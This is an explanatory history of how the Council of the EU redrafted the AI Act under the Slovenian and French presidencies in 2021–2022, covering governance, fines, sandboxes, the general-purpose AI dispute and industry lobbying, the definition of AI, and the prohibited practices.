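# The EU AI Act in the Council under the Slovenian and French presidencies, 2021–2022

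## How the Council worked on the AI Act from April 2021 to June 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The proposal could become law only if the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments amend and adopt laws, agreed on the same text. Slovenia chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2021 and France in the first half of 2022. In those twelve months, national officials went through all 85 articles of the proposal, and Slovenia and France produced the Council's first full redraft.

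The Commission had sorted uses of AI by the danger they pose. Its original text, reproduced in the left-hand column of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), bans harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places (identifying people at a distance, as cameras record them, by comparing faces or other bodily data with a database). Providers may sell high-risk systems, the next category down, only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency rules, so that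 people know what they are dealing with. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software that scores written answers would be high-risk if its provider sold it for marking students' exams, but probably not if the provider sold the same program as a party game. The scheme had no obvious place for a system with no particular purpose, and this gap led to the dispute over general-purpose AI.

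### From working party to ministers

A proposal goes first to a working party, a group of specialist officials from every member state's government. The AI Act went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, or WP TELECOM. There the Commission explains its text, and the delegations, which represent the member states, question it and suggest changes. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, then tries to settle issues the officials could not resolve and prepares files for the ministers. The ministers adopt a general approach, which is the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament. For a law like this one, they need a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

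The presidency of the Council passes to another member state every six months. The state holding it chairs the meetings, decides which articles are discussed and when, and writes the compromise texts, which are redrafts of the proposal for the delegations to discuss. This gives it considerable power, since the other delegations end up debating its wording. But a compromise text does not bind any government. Delegations can reject it, the next presidency can rewrite it (as France did with Slovenia's article on general-purpose AI), and it cannot become the Council's position without the required majority. A presidency can also send ministers a progress report describing the work done and the issues still open. Slovenia and France each sent one through Coreper, and neither asked ministers to approve any articles.

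### Slovenia's partial text

WP TELECOM began work on the AI Act under the Portuguese presidency, which held several meetings between April and June 2021 and a workshop on 8 June. Slovenia followed with eight meetings between 6 July and 16 November, at which the Commission presented the whole proposal. These dates come from Slovenia's progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Slovenia also ran five online workshops that repeated the agendas of earlier meetings and were open to experts from the capitals. The meetings themselves had little room for these experts. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2021) for 12 October gave the format as "1+0", apparently one seat per delegation. The AI Act was second on that agenda, after internet governance.

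Telecommunications ministers first debated the proposal in depth on 14 October 2021, by video conference. The Council of the EU's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021) gives this date, though Slovenia's report gives 15 October. The ministers backed a single law covering all sectors. They asked for more work on its scope, its definitions and its treatment of law enforcement, and they wanted a light governance structure and the lowest possible costs for small firms and start-ups. The meeting was informal and could not make decisions, but it gave officials a direction, and much of what France later did for small firms responded to the ministers' requests.

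Slovenia had meanwhile asked the delegations for written comments on the first 29 articles by 26 October. Slovenia dated this request 5 October, but the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which contains France's first draft, dates it 12 October. The delegations so had two or three weeks to comment on some of the hardest articles in the law. Slovenia reported 18 contributions, but the two tables of contributions that the Council's secretariat compiled on 18 November name 19 governments. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists 17, and a supplement adds Hungary and Ireland. One reply may have come too late for Slovenia's count.

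The partial compromise text followed on 29 November. It covered Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, with a few consequential changes elsewhere. In the draft's introduction, Slovenia cited "time constraints" for leaving out Articles 8 to 22 (Council of the EU, 2021). It presented the text to the working party on 30 November. Ministers took stock on 3 December, before the working party had examined the text in detail. Boštjan Koritnik, the Slovenian minister responsible, judged from the initial reactions that the work was heading in the right direction (Council of the EU, 2021).

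### France's drafts

France began with Slovenia's text, which the working party discussed on 11 January 2022, and then redrafted the rest in instalments. It drew on the comments Slovenia had collected on Articles 8 to 29 and on those most delegations sent at the end of January on Articles 30 to 85. The sequence below is based on France's progress report of 16 May, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022), press accounts of the May meetings, and the drafts.

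| Working party meeting | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | Slovenia's draft of Articles 1–7 and Annexes I–III |
| 11 January 2022 | The same draft, in detail, with France in the chair |
| 18 January | Articles 8–15 (requirements for high-risk systems) and Annex IV |
| 10 and 22 February, 10 and 22 March, 28 April | Further instalments from Article 16 onwards |
| 7 April | Policing and justice provisions, with home affairs officials |
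| 5 May | Articles 70–85 (confidentiality, fines, timetable) |
| 10 May | Articles 56–58a and 63–69 (AI Board, market surveillance) |
| 17 May | Last instalment, including general-purpose AI |
| 17 June | Consolidated text of the whole law, dated 15 June |

Ministers took note of the French report on 3 June and left the work to the incoming Czech presidency, as the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 June 2022* (2022) records. On 15 June France circulated the consolidated text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), and invited the delegations to take note of it and look closely at the latest changes. France ended its presidency with a complete draft that no government had yet accepted.

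### Governance, fines and room to experiment

Slovenia had ended its report with a list of problems for its successor, France. Delegations thought some requirements were vague and others nearly impossible to meet, such as the demand that data sets be complete and free of errors. They also worried that compliance costs and fines could be too high for small firms. France took up all of these points. For instance, data would have to be free of errors only as far as possible.

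France's largest institutional change concerned the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body meant to help authorities apply the law consistently. The Commission had proposed to chair the Board itself, but France gave the chair to a member state and left the Commission a seat without a vote. The Board would have one representative per country and eight independent experts, two each for small firms and start-ups, large companies, academia and civil society. According to Agence Europe's *French Presidency details structure and powers of future European Artificial Intelligence Committee*, both representatives and experts would serve three-year terms, renewable once. The Board could give opinions on its own initiative, advise on changes to the list of high-risk uses, and request guidelines that the Commission would have to issue. France described this as greater autonomy. The Board would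 have been more independent of the Commission, but it would have depended heavily on the governments because their representatives would choose the experts and write the rules of procedure.

France also dropped the idea of a single national supervisory authority, so that each country could divide the work among several bodies. It extended the time for setting up the governance structure from three months to twelve, and the law as a whole would apply 36 months after its entry into force instead of 24. Several member states had raised the question of deadlines, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*.

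The Commission had proposed maximum fines of €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the gravest breaches, with lower tiers of €20 million or 4% and €10 million or 2%. For a small firm the fixed sum would be the higher figure, so a company with sales of €2 million a year could in theory have been fined fifteen times its turnover. France limited fines for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, to a percentage of turnover. In early May the cap was 3% for every kind of breach, which was higher than the 2% for large companies in the lowest tier. By the June text the caps appear to have become 3%, 2% and 1%, and the same company would face a fine of at most €60,000 for a banned practice.

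The remaining changes concern testing. The Commission had proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and try out new systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. France allowed sandbox tests to take place in real-world conditions and ruled out administrative fines for participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. It also added a route outside the sandboxes for systems on the list of high-risk uses. As the Council of the EU's June text sets out, a provider would have to

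- submit a testing plan, to which the authority could object within 30 days;
- register the test in an EU database;
- obtain the informed consent of the people taking part, who could withdraw at any time;
- make sure that people could reverse or disregard the system's output;
- finish within 12 months.

In its progress report, France called this "unsupervised" testing, which is a little misleading because the same draft allows authorities to suspend or end a test when they learn of a serious incident or a breach of the conditions. In June France also withdrew its earlier idea of a new legal basis for collecting personal data in sandboxes, because it feared a court would find it contrary to EU data protection law.

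Microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, received an exemption from running a quality management system. Such a system consists of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product, and France counted it among the main costs for these firms. Microenterprises would still have to manage risks, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents.

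### Gaps in the public record

Every draft and report quoted here carried the marking LIMITE, which the Council puts on papers for restricted circulation. Some still became public quickly. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, linked to the French drafts in its reports on the May meetings. Others became public through requests for access. *Justice sector and high-risk systems*, from the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch, lists papers that the organisation obtained this way, including comments from Portugal, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovakia.

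It is often impossible to tell from the papers which government wanted what. In both progress reports the presidencies wrote of "some delegations", "several Member States" or "many delegations", and hardly ever gave a number. France recorded, for example, that some governments wanted stricter rules on police use of AI and others wanted looser ones, but named neither group. The reports are also not exact records of events. Each had to go through Coreper before the ministers met, and each describes a working party meeting as past when it was still to come. Slovenia's report of 22 November does this, in square brackets, for the meeting of 30 November, and France's report of 16 May does it for the meeting of 17 May.

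The tables of written comments identify some of the delegations and show that several governments were unready. In the Council of the EU's table of November 2021, Slovakia complained that the short deadline and the number of articles had kept it from proposing any wording. It entered a general scrutiny reservation, which means that a delegation is still examining a text and does not yet commit itself, and it wanted the Council's lawyers to say whether the EU had the power to pass such a law. Denmark also had a reservation and was still coordinating its position at home. The Netherlands, which had an outgoing government, urged the Council to put thoroughness before speed.

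These tables are also incomplete. The secretariat released only part of the main one, on 25 January 2022, with many passages replaced by the word DELETED, and the supplement is missing whole pages just after the exceptions for police use of biometric identification. Germany, the EU's largest member state, appears in neither, nor is it among the 21 governments in the table on Articles 30 to 85, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Its absence does not prove that it had no views, since delegations also argue their case in meetings.

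The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and redrafted the text several more times before ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December (SCL, *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2022). On 13 March 2024, the Parliament approved the text it had negotiated with the Council, and the Act, dated 13 June, entered into force on 1 August (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

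## General-purpose AI: from exemption to obligations

Most duties in the Commission's proposal depended on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose system may lack. The same language model can translate letters, write advertising copy or rank job applicants. The Commission did not at first see this as a problem. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission considered a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". On this view, the law would apply to anyone who put a general model to a high-risk use.

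But many companies were starting to use models they had not built. In *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, Williams describes how Microsoft licensed GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, to businesses that turned it into chatbots or used it to summarise reports. Legal experts asked how these businesses could take responsibility for a model they had little control over.

Suppose a large firm develops a language model and sells access to it online. A recruitment company builds the model into a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells the tool to employers. Screening job applications is on the list of high-risk uses, so someone has to make sure the tool meets the requirements. The Slovenian and French presidencies differed on who that should be.

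### Slovenia's exemption

Slovenia added Article 52a to its draft of the Council text on 29 November 2021. Under this article, a general-purpose system would not fall under the law merely because someone sold it, put it into service or used it. Anyone who sold it under their own name, or used it, for a purpose the law regulates would become the provider. So would anyone who built it into another system with such a purpose, even if they had not modified it. These rules would apply whether or not the general-purpose system was open source.

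Recital 70a came closest to defining general-purpose AI systems. (Recitals explain an EU law but do not themselves impose duties.) The recital described these systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. It also stated that they have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law.

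In the example, the recruitment company would have all the duties and the large firm none. The recruitment company would have been the provider of the CV tool anyway, since it developed the tool and sold it under its own name. Article 52a made it certain that the large firm was not also responsible. The article could also apply to people who had never thought of themselves as developers. An employer that bought access to the model and used it directly to sort applications would become a provider, with far heavier duties than an ordinary user.

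The recruitment company would have to show, among other things, that the training data were relevant and representative, although it had probably never seen them. Under Slovenia's recital, providers of general-purpose systems and suppliers of pre-trained models or data "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the firms that depend on them. Article 52a contained no matching duty, so the company could not have relied on it to obtain information if its requests went unanswered.

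### France's selected duties

France replaced Article 52a on 13 May 2022. In the introduction to the draft, published by the Council of the EU, it said it aimed for a better balance between providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who may use them. A new Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, and gave much the same examples as Slovenia had. Such a system may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. The definition covered open-source releases. It was also very broad, since both a modest image-recognition program and GPT-3 could fit it.

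Article 4b then applied some of the high-risk rules to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The rules applied whether or not anyone had yet used the system that way, and whether or not the customer would train the model further. Almost any language model meets this condition, because it could rank CVs. The table compares the main duties of the recruitment company, as provider of a high-risk system, with those of the large firm.

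| Duty of a high-risk provider | What it involves | Applied to the general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Finding, reducing and testing for risks throughout the system's life | Yes |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Checking training and test data for relevance, gaps and bias | Yes |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Giving authorities what they need to judge compliance | Yes |
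| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Logging events automatically while the system runs | No |
| Transparency to users (Article 13) | Making the system understandable and supplying instructions on its abilities, limits and known risks | Instructions only |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enabling people to monitor, override or stop the system | No |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performing consistently and withstanding errors and attacks | Yes |
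| Quality management (Article 17) | Keeping written procedures for design, testing and monitoring | No |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 61) | Collecting and reviewing data on performance | Yes |
| Incident reporting (Article 62) | Telling authorities about serious incidents | No |

The large firm would also have to register the model in an EU database, put the CE marking on it (the mark that shows a product meets EU rules), correct any failure to comply and keep the technical documentation for ten years. If it was based outside the EU, it might need a representative there. It would carry out its own conformity assessment by checking its documentation against the requirements and its development process against its documentation. The recruitment company could assess its CV tool in the same way, as could most providers of systems on the high-risk list, but the large firm would skip checking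 a quality management system.

Slovenia had treated general-purpose systems' lack of an intended purpose as a reason to impose no duties on their providers. Under France's text, wherever one of these requirements mentioned an intended purpose, providers would read it as the system's possible high-risk uses, including those chosen by customers. France also stated that the bans and the transparency rules, such as the one on chatbots, still applied. Slovenia's wording, read literally, had exempted the mere marketing of these systems from every provision of the law.

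The last part of Article 4b was a binding version of Slovenia's recital. The large firm would have to cooperate with the recruitment company and give it the information it needed to comply, while preserving "as appropriate" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The recruitment company would remain the provider of the CV tool, with the full set of duties.

### Two ways out

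Article 4b would not apply to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU definitions have fewer than 250 staff. If a start-up with 40 employees had developed the model, it would have none of these duties. As under the Slovenian text, it would not have to help the recruitment company. The exemption depended on the developer's size, so even a model used in a thousand hiring tools could be exempt if a small enough firm had made it.

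Article 4c offered another exemption, open to firms of any size. Article 4b would not apply if the provider had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. "Any" presumably meant "all", since a provider could otherwise avoid the obligations by excluding a single use. The large firm could therefore state that customers must not use its model for hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness or any other use on the high-risk list. If the recruitment company built its tool despite the ban, it would have to comply on its own.

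The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that noticed or learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse would also have to take all necessary measures to prevent more of it. One recruitment company breaking the rules would probably not be a trend, but several hundred might. The French definition covered both firms that sell access online, which can look for customers who misuse the system and cut them off, and developers that release their models for anyone to download, which usually cannot.

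In a white paper for EU officials, OpenAI wrote that it expected to qualify for the exemption because it reviewed its customers' plans and prohibited risky applications. For example, it would not support the use of GPT-3 to decide whether someone was eligible for a job, but might let a customer use it to suggest wording for job advertisements. OpenAI also found a flaw in the good-faith condition. A company that studies how people could misuse its model will always find reasons to think that they may, so it could lose the exemption while a company that had never checked might keep it. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers who exclude high-risk uses, regularly assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This would have removed the incentive to avoid studying misuse. It would also have benefited OpenAI, which said it already did these things.

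By 15 June France had made only small changes to these articles. In the most telling one, the consolidated text from the Council of the EU no longer required the instructions for use to describe the measures for human oversight. The May draft had required this description even though it did not require a general-purpose system to have any such measures. A new sentence in the recital also explained that general-purpose systems may be high-risk by themselves or components of other high-risk systems.

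### Who is able to comply

The main argument for duties upstream is that companies using a model lack the access needed to fix faults in the model itself. The recruitment company can test its tool on sample CVs and may find that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. It can then add instructions or filters, or give up the project, but it cannot examine the training data or retrain the model. Every other company that uses the same model must deal with the same fault separately. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the Slovenian text had left the work and the liability to small firms with "neither the legal nor practical ability" to see inside the model or fix it.

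Edwards called the French draft a big improvement but objected that its protection of trade secrets could make the duty to share information almost useless, because the firm holding the information would also be the one claiming it was secret. She also objected to the omission of human oversight. She conceded that a general-purpose provider would find it extremely hard to ensure that people can intervene when a system gives unfair results, but thought the companies using the model could do little about it on their own. In the CV example, this seems too pessimistic about simple measures, since the recruitment company can easily have a person review each rejection. Her concern applies better where a reviewer needs to know why the model ranked one applicant above another.

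Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, thought general-purpose systems should meet every requirement in the law. He objected to the partial list of requirements, the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller firms.

Industry's main reply was that developers do not know what customers will do with their systems. In a letter to the Czech presidency in autumn 2022, which Schyns quotes, Microsoft maintained that nobody could comply with any of the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose" of a general-purpose tool. This is an overstatement because a developer can document a model and protect it against attacks without knowing any particular customer. The list of high-risk uses is also finite, so the developer would not have to foresee every use. The objection is much stronger for the data requirements. Article 10 requires training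 data to suit the people and setting the system is meant for. If a provider has to read "intended purpose" as every possible high-risk use, its data must suit job applicants, students, borrowers and asylum seekers across 27 countries, whether or not any customer works in these fields.

Ten industry associations led by the software lobby group BSA made the broader case against including general-purpose AI in a statement on 27 September 2022 (BSA, 2022). They argued that its inclusion would overturn the law's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and discourage companies from adopting AI. The first objection has some force, because most customers of a language model do nothing high-risk with it and the developer would have to comply for the sake of the few who do. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the trade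 association DigitalEurope, made the same point to Williams and cited compliance estimates of €100,000 to €300,000 for a single piece of AI software. But a large developer would pay such a sum once for a model with many customers. If the developer had no duties, each customer with a high-risk product would have to investigate the same model.

*EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) reports that BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi, in an interview on the statement, argued that duties should fall on "the entities best placed" to meet them. Edwards could have agreed with this principle, which supports making the developer answerable for the data and the model, and the recruitment company for how the tool treats applicants. France's draft was an early attempt at this division, though it relied too much on requirements written for products with one purpose.

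### What the lobbying achieved

There is good evidence that technology companies lobbied on these articles. Google had wanted a separate category of "deployers" to carry the duties for high-risk uses, while it supplied them with information. In April 2022, at a conference that Google sponsored and Benifei attended, its vice-president Marian Croak argued against applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose models. In a paper sent to the Commission on 11 July, which Schyns also obtained, Google wrote that such systems "are not themselves high-risk". In September the US government sent the Czech presidency a paper calling risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers very burdensome and in some cases impossible.

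OpenAI's white paper dates from the same month. It remained unpublished until *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on the company's lobbying. OpenAI replied in a statement that policymakers had asked for an overview of its approach. The statement is excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU to avoid that its AI powered tools be considered high risk*.

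Some of the pressure was covert. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology firms had asked some small companies in his network to sign the BSA letter. The alliance advised them against it because an exemption for the big developers would leave their smaller customers to bear the costs of compliance.

It is much harder to show that any of this changed a draft. Williams writes that Slovenia "appeared to heed the industry's advice", and Article 52a resembles what Google had asked for. Facebook had also told the Commission that it was in touch with member states about the law. But no published document connects a company's request to Slovenia's wording. A simpler explanation is that an exemption for systems without a purpose follows almost automatically from the Commission's own argument that only high-risk use matters. France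 moved in the opposite direction a few weeks after Croak's speech.

Most of the documented pressure came after the French draft, so it could only have influenced the Czech presidency's work and the Council's final position. Even there, some governments had needed no persuading in the autumn. Minutes that Schyns obtained show that when the working party discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, some delegations already wanted general-purpose AI left out, while others welcomed its inclusion. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* also covered the meeting. Companies may have convinced the opposing governments earlier. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and Schyns accepts that this secrecy makes the effect difficult to establish, though she concludes that the lobbying "certainly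 appears" to have worked. The group's own summary, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), states more firmly that the campaign "generated the desired results". The documents support Schyns's more cautious judgement better than the summary's.

### From systems to models

In its general approach of December 2022, the Council kept general-purpose systems within the law, though industry had asked for their exclusion. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), some high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but the Commission would decide how to adapt the rules after a consultation and an impact assessment. The delay, which Schyns expected to last at least a year and a half, gave industry more time.

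OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT a few days before ministers adopted that position, and general-purpose AI soon became one of the most contested subjects in the negotiations with the Parliament. In late 2023 France, which had first proposed duties for such AI in the Council, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on the development of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames this opposition on visits to European leaders by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, again without direct proof.

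The adopted Act dropped the attempt to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models because of their general abilities, regardless of how customers use them. Providers must draw up technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

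In the CV example, the recruitment company is still the provider of a high-risk system. The large firm must give it information about the model, as France had proposed, though trade secrets still limit what the firm must disclose. But small developers are no longer exempt merely because of their size, and a developer is not exempt from the chapter on models just because its instructions prohibit high-risk uses.

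These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, describes how providers can meet them. Under its transparency chapter, the recruitment company can ask the large firm for further information it needs to comply and should receive it within 14 days. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports on another Corporate Europe Observatory study, which alleges that large companies pressed the Commission to weaken the Code, and on a letter of protest from the US mission to the EU. Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds both companies, and under its timetable the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August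 2026.

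## What counts as AI, and which uses are banned or high-risk

The duties in the drafts applied only to AI systems. For example, the drafts listed deciding who receives welfare benefits as a high-risk use, but if an authority's software for this purpose was not AI, the requirements on documentation and human oversight did not apply, however many people it affected. The delegations therefore argued about the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) throughout both presidencies.

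### From technique to inference

The Commission defined an AI system as software that meets two conditions. Its developers must have used at least one technique listed in Annex I, and it must be able to generate outputs, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people have set. Annex I had three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
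- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The last group is remarkably wide, since a great deal of ordinary business software uses statistics or searches for the cheapest option.

In the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 29 November 2021, Slovenia replaced this definition with a three-part test. An AI system had to receive data and inputs from machines or people, infer how to reach human-defined objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling" with the techniques in Annex I, and generate outputs that influence its environment. The important change was the requirement to infer. Under the Commission's wording, it was enough that the developers had used a listed technique, whereas Slovenia also looked at what the system does.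 Slovenia wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems" that people do not normally consider AI.

Slovenia also added "generative AI systems" after "content" in the definition's list of outputs, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Commission's definition had already covered content, so the addition probably did not change the scope.

Slovenia's draft kept the list in Annex I the same as in the European Commission's original, with the same groups in the same words. *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also points this out. A week before the draft, in its progress report of 22 November to the Council of the EU, Slovenia had described the list as "refined". It may have planned a revision and then dropped it.

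### A benefits calculator and a credit score

A program that calculates housing benefit might follow rules that officials have written entirely in advance: it adds up the household's income, subtracts an allowance for each child, compares the result with a limit and pays accordingly. Under the Commission's definition, the program counts as AI only if its developers used a technique listed in Annex I. A few conditions and some arithmetic are probably not a "logic-based approach", but the annex doesn't specify how simple a program has to be to fall outside that category. Slovenia's wording excludes the program more clearly, because the officials worked out how to reach the objective and the program only follows their instructions.

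The office could rebuild the calculator as an expert system, with the same rules in a knowledge base and an inference engine that draws conclusions by applying them to the facts about each family. Annex I lists knowledge bases, inference engines and symbolic reasoning, and reasoning is enough to meet Slovenia's test. The new program would probably count as AI, although every family would receive the same payment as before.

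A bank can build a credit-scoring model by running a machine-learning program on the records of 100,000 past borrowers to find out how well income, debts and missed payments predict default. The resulting model meets both the Commission's definition of AI and Slovenia's. But the bank may then turn it into a fixed scorecard, with 40 points for a steady job and minus 25 for a missed payment, and use simple software to add up each applicant's points. The Commission's wording still covers the scorecard because the bank developed it with a listed technique. Slovenia's wording requires the system itself to infer how to reach the objective, and it is unclear whether learning that ended before the first customer applied would count. Such learning probably should count, since many trained models stop learning before release and the definition would otherwise miss much of modern AI.

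### Too narrow or too broad

Civil-liberties groups criticised the new definition before it was published. Access Now's *EU policy makers* (2021), a joint statement with the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, warned on 23 November that simpler systems for managing welfare payments and judging creditworthiness would fall outside the law. The two groups argued that a system's effect on people should count, whatever its technology. They also predicted that organisations would have an incentive to choose older techniques over machine learning to avoid the rules. LSTS, a law and technology research group in Brussels, objected that Slovenia's recital 6 would exclude automated decision-making systems as "classic software". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had complained about the scope of the Commission's text, and its February 2022 update to *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI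 Regulation?* (2021) found that Slovenia's draft had not fixed the problem.

Others thought the law would apply to far too much. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland worried that the Commission's definition could cover ordinary automated processes. The think tank Center for Data Innovation (2023) pointed out that AI is used, mostly without harm, in washing machines and Spotify's recommendations, and it welcomed the Council's later move towards a narrower definition.

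These examples only weakly support the complaint, because music recommendation was not on the high-risk list and calling it AI would have required very little of Spotify. The complaint is stronger against the list itself. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format is arguably a recruitment system, so it could have been high-risk even though it ranks nobody.

The civil-liberties groups were right that a badly written rule can deprive as many families of benefits as a badly trained model. But some of the requirements make little sense for a program with fixed rules, because it has no training data to examine for bias and anyone who can read the rules can find the mistake. The affected families usually cannot read them, though, and excluding the calculator from the AI Act also removes the duty to document how it works.

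### Why France kept the definition

In its May 2022 report to the Council of the EU, France said some member states still found the definition ambiguous and "too broad", with no clear way to tell AI from traditional software. Yet the recital on the definition in France's June Council text repeats Slovenia's wording. France had spent most of its six months on the articles Slovenia had not reached, and it made only minor technical adjustments when it put the parts together. It listed the definition first among the issues that needed more discussion. France most likely left the dispute to its successor.

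The governments also disagreed about who could change the definition later. The Commission wanted the power to update Annex I through delegated acts, which let it amend parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Since the definition depended on the annex, the Commission could have brought new kinds of software under the law by adding a technique to it. The Commission wanted a similar power to add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III.

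Slovenia restricted both powers. New techniques would have to fit the definition in Article 3(1), so the Commission could not use the annex to bypass the requirement to infer. The Commission had wanted to hold the powers indefinitely, but they would now last five years at a time and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objected. The Commission would also have to assess every 24 months whether either list needed changing and report its findings. It had originally proposed an annual assessment. In *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) welcomed the 24-month requirement as an obligation to update the high-risk list, but the draft required only an assessment.

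Some governments told France that the powers were still too broad. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, later took a similar view, arguing that nobody should be able to change the definition outside the EU's legislative process. Such a definition therefore has to be broad enough from the start to cover techniques nobody has invented yet, which Boone also recommends.

The Czech presidency took up both disputes within weeks. In its draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), it limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches and described these techniques in recitals. It replaced delegated acts with implementing powers, which the Commission exercises under member states' control. It also stated that a system using "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations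 automatically is not AI. That excludes the simple benefits calculator. Expert systems remain a difficult case because the presidency counted them as AI while acknowledging that human experts usually write their rules.

### Wider bans and an exemption for research

Slovenia narrowed the definition of AI but widened two of the bans. The Commission's proposal had prohibited social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. Slovenia extended the ban to private companies. As Malgieri and Tiani note, it also extended the ban to any kind of evaluation, whereas the Commission had covered only judgements of "trustworthiness".

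The ban on social scoring still applied only when the score led to people being treated harmfully, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that was unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. For example, an online shop could not score customers on their political posts and sell the scores to landlords who turned low scorers away. Slovenia's recital protected lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, so a bank could still judge borrowers on their repayment record.

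The Commission had also proposed banning systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour harmfully. Slovenia added people's social or economic situation, and extended the ban to systems that have this effect without anyone intending it. A betting app that finds people in debt and pushes them to keep gambling might therefore be banned. But the harm had to be physical or psychological. Slovenia's recital left purely financial losses to consumer protection law. Malgieri and Tiani saw the changes as a possible first response to critics who had found the Commission too lenient towards companies that manipulate consumers.

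Both changes remained in the adopted Act. It bans social scoring by companies as well as authorities and protects people in a specific social or economic situation. It also refers to "significant harm", which can include financial harm.

Slovenia's exemption for research covered AI systems, and their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also covered research on AI that does not lead to a system being sold or put into service. A university could build an experimental emotion-recognition system under this exemption, but a company developing one for sale could not rely on it once the work led to a product. Commercial programs would remain under the law even when scientists used them.

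Malgieri and Tiani objected that research can harm people, especially tests of emotion recognition or biometric categories with no scientific basis. They preferred to give researchers access to regulatory sandboxes, where an authority would supervise the work. Slovenia called for recognised ethical standards, but only in a recital. The adopted Act keeps the research exemption, but the part covering research before a product's release does not apply to companies testing products in real-world conditions.

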